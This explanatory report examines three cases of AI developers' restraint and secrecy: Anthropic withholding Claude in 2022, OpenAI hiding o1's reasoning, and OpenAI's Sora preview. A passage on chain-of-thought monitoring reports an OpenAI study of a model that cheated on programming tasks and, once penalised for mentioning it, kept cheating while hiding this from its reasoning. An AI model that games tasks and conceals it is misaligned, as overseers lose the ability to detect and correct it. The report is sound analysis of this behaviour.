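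Still, decent evidence suggests that the worry about rivals came before ChatGPT. In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, released a podcast interview in which Amodei said that Anthropic should not race ahead of other organisations or stir up excitement about giant models. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen later described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Branwen came away believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move first. *Anthropic*, Singh's November 2026 retrospective in the magazine *Open*, describes a debate on the company's internal chat in the summer of 2022. Some employees wanted to wait because they thought a successful Claude would make other laboratories hurry and skimp on testing.

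Branwen's and Singh's accounts both date from years afterwards. The interview is the only one of the three sources that Anthropic could not have shaped with knowledge of ChatGPT's effects, but it is about hype in general, since the first Claude was at most still in training. Together, the three sources make the motive credible enough to count this as a case of restraint toward rivals, although safety research and perhaps cost were also reasons.

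### Why OpenAI launched when it did

Journalists have given three overlapping accounts of why ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The accounts have different implications for whether Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private worked.

The earliest detailed account, in the *New York Times*, appeared about two months after the launch. OpenAI had spent the year preparing GPT-4 and planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November its executives changed their minds. According to people with knowledge of the company, some of them worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought that quickly releasing something built on an older model would bring in feedback that could improve the new one. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, and launched it thirteen days later. The article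 doesn't name the rivals the executives were worried about.

The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a different explanation, which *Forbes* published in February 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the magazine that nobody at the company had been very enthusiastic about the chatbot. Altman and colleagues shelved it in the autumn to work on assistants for particular fields. They reversed the decision in November, after those alternatives failed to catch on inside the company and after tools such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, set off a burst of activity in AI. The quoted passage doesn't mention Anthropic.

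Reuters reported that OpenAI rushed out its chat assistant because of Anthropic. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had at one point considered launching it in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. When rumours of Anthropic's project arrived in mid-November 2022, Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could. One of the sources remembered suddenly having to ship it in two weeks. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had reported much the same in *The Atlantic* in November 2023, and Hao told the story again in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). They too reported that executives said a launch would help them collect data for GPT-4.

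Each kind of source has a weakness. In early 2023 OpenAI's leaders, speaking on the record, had little reason to say that a 50-person competitor had panicked them. The people who spoke to Reuters were recalling events from three and a half years earlier, while the two companies were competing over customers and stock market listings. But Hao and Warzel published the rumour story long before 2026, so that year's rivalry can't have produced it. Some of the same people may have spoken to all these reporters, which would make the agreement between their reports weaker evidence.

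The accounts fit together fairly well. OpenAI already had an unreleased chatbot, its alternatives were disappointing, and its executives could see that the public was getting interested in AI tools. These reasons made a launch attractive, but they don't explain why staff had to do it in two weeks, when GPT-4 was only months away. A rumour that a competitor was about to launch first explains the rush. Most likely, Anthropic's chatbot was one of several reasons OpenAI launched ChatGPT and determined the timing.

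### How many months

If Anthropic had launched Claude on 1 September 2022 and OpenAI had responded in two weeks, as it later did in November, ChatGPT would have come out in mid-September, about eleven weeks before its actual release. If OpenAI had instead heard nothing about Claude and waited for GPT-4, ChatGPT would have come out on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after its actual release. On the Reuters account, then, keeping Claude private delayed ChatGPT by about eleven weeks, and could have delayed it by about 26 if news of Claude had not leaked.

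The fifteen weeks depend on which account is right:

| Account | What prompted the launch | ChatGPT's likely date if OpenAI had heard no rumour | Time the leak cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters; Hao and Warzel | Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot | March 2023 | About 15 weeks |
| *New York Times* | Fear of rivals in general; wish for feedback | Between November 2022 and March 2023 | Up to 15 weeks |
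| *Forbes*, quoted by Willison | Failed alternatives; excitement over other AI tools | November 2022 | None |

The eleven-week estimate is less certain because it concerns a launch that never took place. If a rumour made OpenAI rush in November, a real product in September should have alarmed it at least as much. But OpenAI's chatbot may not have been ready to ship in September, and a longer preparation time would shrink the gain. If OpenAI had needed six weeks instead of two, keeping Claude private would have gained only about seven weeks.

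Claude might also have flopped if Anthropic had released it. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot in 2022 to little interest, and withdrew another language model, Galactica, after three days. Neither seems to have made OpenAI hurry. If the public had ignored Claude too, OpenAI might have kept to its own schedule, so keeping Claude private would have gained nothing.

Secrecy may have had more to gain than the *Forbes* account first suggests. According to *Forbes*, OpenAI had put its chatbot aside in the autumn. In Song and Zhao's model, secrecy works best when a rival is about to give up, which is close to OpenAI's situation. A popular Claude in September could have kept OpenAI's project going. But OpenAI revived its chatbot within weeks, for reasons unrelated to any demonstration by Anthropic.

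OpenAI learned from the rumour only that it might come second. It can't have learned much about feasibility, because it had nearly finished GPT-4, and several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 while they were at OpenAI. Amodei said in the 2026 interview that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful such models were. Urgency is one of the ways a demonstration can speed up a rival, and in this case a rumour was enough to create it.

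In the summer of 2022 nobody, including Anthropic, knew how badly the public wanted a chatbot, so showing Claude to a few journalists couldn't have revealed it. OpenAI's staff doubted that a chatbot built on a two-year-old model would interest anyone. Then ChatGPT signed up a million users in five days and more than 30 million in two months. Google declared a "code red", Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, and the Chinese company Baidu prepared a competitor. Amodei suggested on another podcast in 2023 that Google's reaction might matter ten times more than anything else that had happened. These companies were responding to the success of a product, so the case supports withholding a release much more strongly than withholding a demonstration.

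The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 may not have advanced the frontier. ChatGPT ran on an older model, and GPT-4 still came out in early 2023, as OpenAI had planned. The early launch brought forward the money and the competition, which presumably sped up the development of later models, though nobody has measured by how much.

Perrigo notes that ChatGPT also alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and by July 2023 Amodei was testifying about them to the US Senate. If Anthropic's silence did delay the boom by eleven weeks, it probably delayed this government attention too.

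### How the rumour got out

Nobody has published an account of how OpenAI heard about Claude. Critics of Anthropic have suggested that someone at OpenAI saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude and was impressed, though the person who proposed this gave it only about a 30% chance. OpenAI may also have heard through Anthropic's business partners. According to Singh, a handful of companies, including Notion, Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo, had been testing Claude for months by March 2023. If some of them had started by mid-November, a good many people outside Anthropic already knew about the model. The two companies were also in the same city, and their employees had many acquaintances in common.

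A defender of Anthropic answered the critics by ranking actions by how much they speed up AI development. Building nothing speeds it up least, and building a system in complete secrecy is only a little worse. Next come building one that competitors find out about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it to customers, which is the worst. By this ranking, Anthropic did better than OpenAI, and the company that launched is responsible for the boom.

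That seems a fair way to assign credit. But it doesn't show how much time Anthropic gained, because the ranking orders the steps without measuring the distance between them. In November 2022, going from complete secrecy to a rumour may have lost Anthropic fifteen weeks, more than going all the way from a rumour to a product launch.

### A signal that OpenAI could not read

The most favourable assessment of Anthropic's decision came in October 2023 from Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, writing for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology. Toner was then a member of OpenAI's board. The three wrote about costly signals, which are statements or actions where the sender will lose something if it doesn't follow through. A rival has little reason to believe a company that merely says it is cautious, but has more reason if the company gives up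 revenue to be cautious.

"Decoding Intentions" distinguishes four kinds of cost. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, sink money at the start, accept costs that fall due later (installment costs), or pay up front and recoup the expense over time (reducible costs). The paper classes Anthropic's delay as an installment cost. It argues that by waiting until another company had released something as capable, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Altman complained to Toner that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising a competitor.

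But a signal works only if someone receives it. In November 2022 Anthropic had not told the public that Claude existed or that it was choosing not to release it. OpenAI heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, but either did not hear or did not believe that Anthropic planned to hold it back. The restraint became public only in March 2023, too late to affect ChatGPT's release. It could still influence how other companies and governments judged Anthropic's later promises, which is closer to what the CSET paper describes.

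Amodei compared the 2022 decision to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The Reuters account describes a different game, in which OpenAI was apparently content to wait until March as long as it thought it would be first, and launched early only when it thought it might not be. The firms in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model behave the same way, patenting early for fear that a rival is about to.

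In a prisoner's dilemma, reassuring OpenAI would have been useless, since OpenAI would have launched anyway. In a race to be first, a believable message that Claude was staying private might have kept ChatGPT on its original schedule. But Anthropic would have had to confirm that Claude existed, and OpenAI would have had to trust people who had left two years earlier because they distrusted its leadership. If Anthropic was already testing Claude with partners by then, it may also have been moving toward some kind of launch, in which case it could not honestly have promised to keep Claude private.

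### What the decision cost

Perrigo estimated in 2024 that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. According to NDTV, Amodei said the decision had been very expensive and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it. ChatGPT had 800 million users by November 2025. Reuters estimated that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, during which it also followed OpenAI into reasoning models.

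Anthropic later caught up. In late 2025 an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, put OpenAI on the defensive, and OpenAI moved people and computers into its own coding product. By November 2026 Anthropic was selling shares to the public and was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Singh's headline. OpenAI had been aiming for around $1 trillion. Anthropic might be worth even more if it had launched first, but it sold mainly to businesses and did not need the consumer market to do well. Many people concerned with AI safety also took keeping Claude private as proof that Anthropic would put safety ahead of money, and that reputation helped it attract recruits and early backers.

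In the CSET paper's terms, the cost turned out to be partly reducible. That makes the decision a less impressive signal than it seemed in 2023, when nobody could know that Anthropic would recover so well, but easier to recommend to other companies.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Many people took Anthropic's reason for releasing Claude in 2023 as a general rule that the company would let someone else show each new level of capability first. Branwen had understood Anthropic's position this way in October 2022. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, also believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The first two versions of Claude fitted this rule. GPT-4 overtook the first version on the day Claude launched, and Claude 2 was also weaker than GPT-4.

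Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in March 2024 did not fit its earlier restraint. The company presented the model as better than its competitors, and Perrigo judged it by some measures the most capable system then available to the public. Critics argued that Anthropic was misleading people either way, because either the marketing was wrong or Claude 3 really was better than its rivals and Anthropic had broken an understanding that had won it money, staff and goodwill. They also pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

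One employee defended Anthropic by writing that, before joining, they had never got the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. They described its strategy as thinking carefully about when to release things and advancing capabilities where this helped safety research. Other employees said later that staying behind the frontier had been a priority in practice for a while, but never a commitment. Some people outside the company thought the dispute was about a small difference. They said that, apart from one test of graduate-level science questions, Claude 3 was not much better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and that it did worse than a more recent version.

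Branwen added that the pitch to investors and the promise to others were not strictly contradictory, since a company could build an overwhelming lead in private and still release only its second-best model. The critics doubted that investors would put in billions on those terms.

The defenders are right that the public record contains no written promise. In 2023 Anthropic had said only that it would be thoughtful, which commits a company to very little. But Anthropic was at best careless about what people believed. Two well-informed people who had dealt with Amodei came away with the same specific belief, and the company does not seem to have corrected it until Claude 3 made the question unavoidable.

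The vagueness also weakened the policy as a way of slowing the race. A firm rule that Anthropic would never go first might have made competitors less afraid of a sudden launch. But OpenAI had little reason to relax over a rule that even Anthropic's investors and employees described in different ways. Such a rule also can't delay the field longer than the least patient developer is willing to wait, as Szilard found with Joliot in 1939.

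### From waiting for a rival to waiting for everyone

By the time it released Claude 3, Anthropic had changed its test for withholding models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 included what the newsletter Memorandum describes as a hard pledge never to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. The test was now whether Anthropic could handle a model safely, rather than whether releasing it would show competitors something new, as in 2022. Anthropic could release a model that passed even if it was the best in the world. One critic of Claude 3 wrote that, if the policy had made it acceptable to push the frontier, this was an important shift that Anthropic had communicated badly.

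In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop unilaterally. That June it published Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's report *When AI builds itself*, which argued that the world should keep open the option of slowing down. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, the report said that Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same position in the prospectus for the company's share sale: Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others did, but any slowing of frontier development had to be industry-wide. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI systems to improve AI.

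The 2022 experience is a reasonable argument for this position, since Anthropic held back alone and a competitor launched within months. But one would also expect this position from a company with far more to lose than Anthropic had in 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from that experience and how much from financial interest.

Anthropic still sometimes acts alone. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei defended the company's record partly by pointing to the four months for which it had held back its Mythos model. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*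 (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", moved more than 100 staff to safety work and asked Congress for rules.

The six-week delay in 2026 is about half as long as the one Anthropic's silence may have produced in 2022. In 2022 Anthropic had the model and hid it, so competitors could only guess at its plans. In 2026 it announced that it did not yet have the model and would not start on it before January. Competitors can take that as reassurance or as a chance to get ahead, but they are less likely to rush because of a rumour of a secret launch.

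OpenAI's internal messages from November 2022, if released, could show whether talk of Claude really set ChatGPT's launch date, but not how OpenAI would have reacted to a Claude launch that September or whether the public would have wanted Claude. The case is also an odd one to generalise from. People know about it because the secret leaked, ChatGPT succeeded far more than expected, and Anthropic later chose to talk about it. If another company kept a chatbot private in those years and no competitor heard of it, that company may have gained more time than Anthropic did, and no outsider would know.

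## Case record: OpenAI hides o1's reasoning

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, two versions of a new kind of model, o1, that wrote out its reasoning before it answered. It also published test scores for a stronger version that was not ready yet. Anthropic had withheld a whole model in 2022, but OpenAI hid only the reasoning, and users could read the answers and a summary of it. Ten weeks after the release, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed a model with similar mathematics scores, and in January 2025 it released the weights of a model about as good as the full o1.

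### How o1 works

Researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better on hard problems if they write out the steps first. Users could get this effect by adding "think step by step" to a question. OpenAI trained o1 to write out its steps well through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones and to change its approach when it got stuck.

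o1 far outperformed OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000.

OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one plotted against the computing power used in training and the other against the computing power used while answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The horizontal scales were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount. The charts were probably more useful to a competitor than any single score, because they suggested that o1 was an early point on a rising curve and that a laboratory could move further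 along it by spending more on computing power.

### What OpenAI showed and what it kept

OpenAI withheld o1's raw chain of thought and most details of how it built the model. It did not say which problems it used in training, how it scored o1's attempts, how big the model was or how much computing power it used.

But OpenAI made an exception to the first of these. The launch post included several full chains of thought from o1-preview, on problems such as a crossword and the acidity of a solution. In the mathematics example, the model started to state the degree of a polynomial, stopped because it had not worked it out yet, and then calculated it. These samples were far too few to train a model on, but they showed competitors what good reasoning text looked like, including the false starts.

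Customers who used o1 through OpenAI's programming interface also paid for the hidden text. Willison (2024) explained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI billed for these "reasoning tokens" (a token is a short piece of text) and suggested allowing about 25,000 per request. A competitor with an account could therefore estimate how long o1 worked on a problem, but couldn't see what it wrote.

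OpenAI's researchers also discussed the approach in public. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the o1 team used the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which is hard to solve but easy to check. With enough time, a solver can try possibilities until one works. The example suggests starting with problems that have checkable answers, as DeepSeek did, though it reveals nothing about OpenAI's training code.

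Competitors also had some warning before September. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which had done well on school-level mathematics. In July 2024, it reported that the project was now called Strawberry and resembled a published Stanford method that trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct answer. Anyone who believed these reports knew the general direction of OpenAI's work two months before o1 came out, but no published account shows that a competitor changed its plans because of them.

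### OpenAI's three reasons

On launch day OpenAI gave three reasons for its decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

Of its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning, OpenAI explained monitoring in the most detail. If the reasoning text is legible and accurately reflects how the model reaches its answers, the developer can read it for signs that, say, the model is manipulating a user. But if training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it is about to do. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. The resulting text might be offensive or dangerous, and OpenAI did not want to show it to customers.

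OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. Willison took it to mean that the company didn't want other developers to train their models on reasoning it had paid to produce. Four months later Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, confirmed this, writing that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation" (eWeek, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*).

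Some readers suspected that OpenAI used the monitoring argument mostly to cover its commercial motive. They noticed that the same post described building OpenAI's behaviour policies into the chain of thought, which seems to contradict leaving it alone. Both statements can be true if OpenAI taught the model its rules and how to reason about them but did not score the reasoning for obedience. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, but the monitoring and commercial motives were probably both real, since either would have been enough to justify the decision.

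Nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI wanted to slow the field down for safety reasons. It was protecting a trade secret, and it advertised the capability widely. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well holding back for safety works, but good evidence about what competitors can do when they have seen a demonstration but not the details.

### Who followed, and how closely

| First shown | Model | Days after o1 | Evidence of a match |
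|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | Level with o1-preview on two mathematics tests, by DeepSeek's account |
| 27 November 2024 | Alibaba QwQ | 76 | 50% on AIME, against 45% for o1-preview; well behind on science |
| 19 December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | Same approach; no clear match with o1 at launch |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 130 | 80% on AIME, against 74% for o1 in September |
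| By 21 January 2025 | Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | 131 | Level with o1 or better, by Moonshot's account |

These models matched different things. DeepSeek (2024) claimed parity for its preview only in mathematics and only with o1-preview, the weaker model that customers could use. It also published its own chart showing accuracy rising with the length of the reasoning, so within ten weeks it had reproduced the pattern as well as the scores.

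QwQ, which Willison (2024) described in *QwQ* as "clearly inspired by" o1, was the first of the five with open weights. It roughly matched o1-preview on AIME. The five-point gap between their scores amounts to only one or two problems, since the 2024 exams had 30 in total. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, QwQ scored 54.5%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%.

Google's model used the same general method as o1 and, according to Maginative's *Google unveils Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, displayed its reasoning to users as it ran. The release shows that Google had a reasoning model by December, but not that it had caught up with OpenAI.

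R1 is the clearest match for o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accompanying paper, reports a score of 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. R1 was slightly behind on science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and about level in competitive programming. DeepSeek took o1's figures from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. R1's weights were public, so anyone with the hardware could check its scores. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) appeared a day after R1's release and relied on Moonshot's technical report for the claim that Kimi matched o1.

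R1 matched o1 nineteen weeks after OpenAI published o1's scores in September. For most of that time, competitors could see the scores but could not use the full model, which OpenAI did not release to customers until 5 December, less than seven weeks before R1.

### What helped the followers

DeepSeek's paper describes o1 as the first to improve results by using a longer chain of thought when answering, and describes how to do this effectively as an open question. DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI that longer reasoning worked, and roughly how well, but had to find its own training method.

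The method it found was surprisingly simple. DeepSeek took its existing language model and gave it problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model wrote a group of solutions, and a program gave each a reward for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning in the right place. Training then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

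Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, $G$ is the number of solutions in the group, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that solution. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions, of which 4 are correct and earn 1 and 12 are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct solution and about −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the text of the correct solutions more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model an example of good reasoning.

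DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for o1. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to revisit earlier steps, although DeepSeek had not told it to do either. R1-Zero is the best evidence that a strong competitor did not need o1's raw chain of thought. DeepSeek produced similar text by rewarding right answers, using a technique it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out.

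The finished R1 did start from a few thousand examples of long reasoning. DeepSeek got some of them by prompting models with a long chain of thought as an example, and the paper doesn't identify where that chain came from. It could have come from OpenAI's published samples or from R1-Zero's output.

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried two methods that didn't work well enough, and it might have skipped them if OpenAI had explained how it trained o1. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the answer. The other was a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo. OpenAI had itself published research on step-by-step scoring in 2023, which DeepSeek cites. DeepSeek doesn't say in its paper how long these experiments took.

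Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement deserves some weight because OpenAI was at the same time telling Axios that DeepSeek may have trained on its models' outputs (*OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek added that the data for its base model ended in July 2024, before anyone had released an advanced reasoning model. It acknowledged that the data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers could have improved the base model but could not have contained o1's hidden reasoning.

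The launch seems to have changed Moonshot's priorities more than its knowledge. Flood Sung, a Kimi researcher, later wrote that a co-founder had found long chains of thought effective in small arithmetic experiments more than a year before the launch. The company had put the idea aside because long outputs are slow and expensive, and had worked on reading long documents instead. After o1, it decided that performance mattered more than cost. Sung has some reason to say that Moonshot nearly came first, but also admits that the company made a mistake, which makes the account easier to believe.

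Anthropic reacted similarly. Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, according to three people quoted in the Reuters story that Daily Sabah reprinted. Anthropic released its first model with an extended reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, 165 days after o1's launch. This is unusually direct testimony that one developer's demonstration redirected another's staff, but it doesn't establish when Anthropic would have made the change otherwise. If OpenAI had said nothing, DeepSeek's preview, which was out by late November, might have prompted the same change.

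### After R1

DeepSeek's chatbot showed R1's reasoning to anyone for free. Altman said in February 2025 that the visible reasoning had appealed to users but was no research breakthrough, according to KrASIA's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman weighs in on DeepSeek, says it did nice work*. OpenAI had already promised a more detailed view of its own models' reasoning in a public question-and-answer session at the end of January, and it credited R1 with changing its mind, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*.

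The change came on 6 February, for a new model, o3-mini. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process*, attributed it to pressure from rivals including DeepSeek. Users saw a fuller but still rewritten account of the model's reasoning. After o3-mini finished reasoning, a further step removed unsafe material, simplified complicated ideas and translated the text into the user's language.

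In the same session, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). In August 2025 the company released two open-weights models, gpt-oss, whose raw reasoning anyone could read. They were weaker than its best models, whose reasoning stayed hidden. One would expect this if competition was a large part of the motive, since a weaker model's reasoning reveals less to competitors.

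Google and Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, showing users less of their models' reasoning over time. Google had advertised visible reasoning as an advantage of Flash Thinking, and its *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* told users they could trace the model's line of reasoning. In May 2025 Google replaced the full text with summaries, and many developers complained. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7's reasoning in full in February 2025, then began summarising longer chains with Claude 4 that May. Within nine months of o1's launch, both companies had adopted some version of the practice OpenAI started. DeepSeek and Alibaba could not do the same with their open models, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer can read everything it writes.

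### Does hidden reasoning help or hinder safety research?

Willison objected on launch day that developers could no longer see how o1 had handled a complicated request, and called this a big step backwards. Safety researchers objected to the warnings that OpenAI began sending within days to users whose prompts seemed designed to bring out the hidden reasoning. Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that paid people to find flaws in AI systems, received one and said it hindered safety testing of the model.

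OpenAI said that monitoring would work if the chain of thought was faithful and legible, but outsiders can't test whether it is faithful without seeing it. A summary doesn't help much, because the process that writes it may have removed the passages that matter. The public therefore had to trust OpenAI both to read the text and to report honestly what it found.

OpenAI replies that a model's reasoning is worth reading only if nobody has trained the model to make it look good. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported evidence for this. They studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote about it in its reasoning. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it.

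DeepSeek's experience suggests that developers do face this sort of pressure when reasoning is visible. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. In the last stage of training, it also judged both the reasoning and the answer for harmlessness. Both steps are sensible for text that customers will read, but OpenAI said a developer must avoid them if it wants to use the text for monitoring.

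But this is an argument against training the reasoning to look good. It supports hiding the reasoning from the public only because publishing it would tempt a developer to train it that way. It doesn't justify hiding the text from outside safety researchers, who would rather read it raw. A developer can show it to a few of them under a confidentiality agreement without giving competitors anything to train on, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it let METR read reasoning from GPT-5 during an evaluation. The developer still chooses its own examiners, so this only partly answers the objection.

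### Which routes the decision closed

A demonstration can help a rival in five ways, and OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning restricted only two of them, distillation and technical detail, neither completely. Competitors could still train on o1's answers and summaries, and they could learn from the charts, the sample chains of thought and what OpenAI's researchers said in interviews. The launch helped them in the other three ways by proving that the method worked, showing which direction to take and giving them a reason to hurry.

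Even if OpenAI had shown all of o1's reasoning, DeepSeek could not have collected any of it before 12 September. Hiding it therefore delayed R1-Lite-Preview by at most 69 days and R1 by at most 130, the time from that date to each release. The real delays must be shorter, because DeepSeek would have needed time to collect the text, train on it and test the result. They are probably much shorter, given how capable R1-Zero became without any examples of reasoning.

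Groups with weaker models and less computing power had more to lose from OpenAI hiding o1's reasoning. DeepSeek found that a smaller model improved far more by training on R1's reasoning than by going through reinforcement learning itself, so o1's reasoning would presumably have been valuable to these groups in September 2024. They had to wait until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which could generate as much reasoning text as they wanted.

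## Case record: Showing a system without giving access

OpenAI previewed its video generator, Sora, on 15 February 2024. It published sample videos and an outline of the method, but let only chosen testers use the system. It released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December, 298 days later. By then at least five other companies had shown similar video generators, and four of them had opened theirs to the public. OpenAI did roughly the reverse with o1 in September 2024, when it let customers use the model but hid the reasoning. The Sora preview also differed from Anthropic's handling of Claude in 2022, when Anthropic had a working chatbot and showed the public nothing.

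### Why OpenAI showed Sora, and why it waited

OpenAI's *Sora*, the page that accompanied the preview, gave three reasons for showing the model so early. Red teamers, outside experts who try to get harmful results out of a system, would test it for misinformation, hateful content and bias. Artists, designers and filmmakers would advise on how to make it useful. The public would get some idea of what AI would soon be able to do. OpenAI planned to build a tool for detecting Sora's videos and to filter the prompts and finished frames before any release.

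OpenAI gave no release date for Sora, and people outside the company offered explanations for the wait. Interconnects' *Text-to-video AI models are already abundant, but the products?*, from June 2024, recalled a general assumption that OpenAI would not risk a release before that November's American election. It also mentioned cost, and rumours that a model like Sora took five or ten minutes to produce a clip. OpenAI's executives gave similar reasons. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* in March that the company would not release anything it wasn't confident about where elections were concerned, and that Sora was much more expensive to run than its other models. In October, Kevin Weil said that OpenAI still had to improve the model, prevent impersonation and find enough computing power. In December, five weeks after the election, OpenAI released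 a faster version called Sora Turbo.

None of these explanations involves a fear of helping rivals. Such a fear would have made little sense, since OpenAI had already shown competitors the videos. Sora is a good test of how much a demonstration helps rivals when nobody can use the product, though it isn't a case of restraint toward them.

### What the technical report gave away

OpenAI also published a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), on the day of the preview. It describes Sora as a diffusion transformer, which combines two established techniques. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, so it can start from pure noise and turn it step by step into a picture. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models.

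Sora compresses a video into a smaller representation and cuts this into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time. In training, the transformer receives patches with noise added and learns to predict the clean ones. To make a new video, Sora cleans a grid of random patches, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

The report also included practical advice. OpenAI got better framing by training on videos in their original shapes than by cropping them all to squares. It trained a separate model to write detailed captions for the training videos, which made Sora follow prompts more closely, and it used GPT to expand users' short prompts into long ones. The report showed the same clip generated after a base amount of training computation, four times that amount and 32 times that amount, with the image improving from a smear to a recognisable dog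 in the snow. Competitors could see from this, as from the o1 charts, that they could expect better results by spending more.

OpenAI left out the model's size, the sources of its training data, the amount of computation and the implementation details. Mowshowitz, in *Sora What* (2024), remarked that the innovations OpenAI was willing to discuss seemed to be things like not cropping the videos, and presumed that it was keeping more important ones secret. The investment firm Factorial Funds estimated that training Sora had taken between 4,200 and 10,500 Nvidia H100 chips running for a month.

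Sora's basic design was already public, however. William Peebles, one of the project's leaders, had published the diffusion transformer with Saining Xie in December 2022, for still images. In December 2023, researchers at Google and Stanford published W.A.L.T, a video generator that also combined diffusion with a transformer. OpenAI's report cites both papers. Competitors lacked evidence that the combination would work this well with far more computation. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* said at the time that Sora showed diffusion transformers work well for video.

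### The rivals of 2024

| System | First shown in 2024 | Days after Sora's preview | Public access | Work before the preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidu (Shengshu, China) | 27 April | 72 | July | Related design published in 2022 |
| Veo (Google) | 14 May | 89 | Waiting list | Several video models since 2022 |
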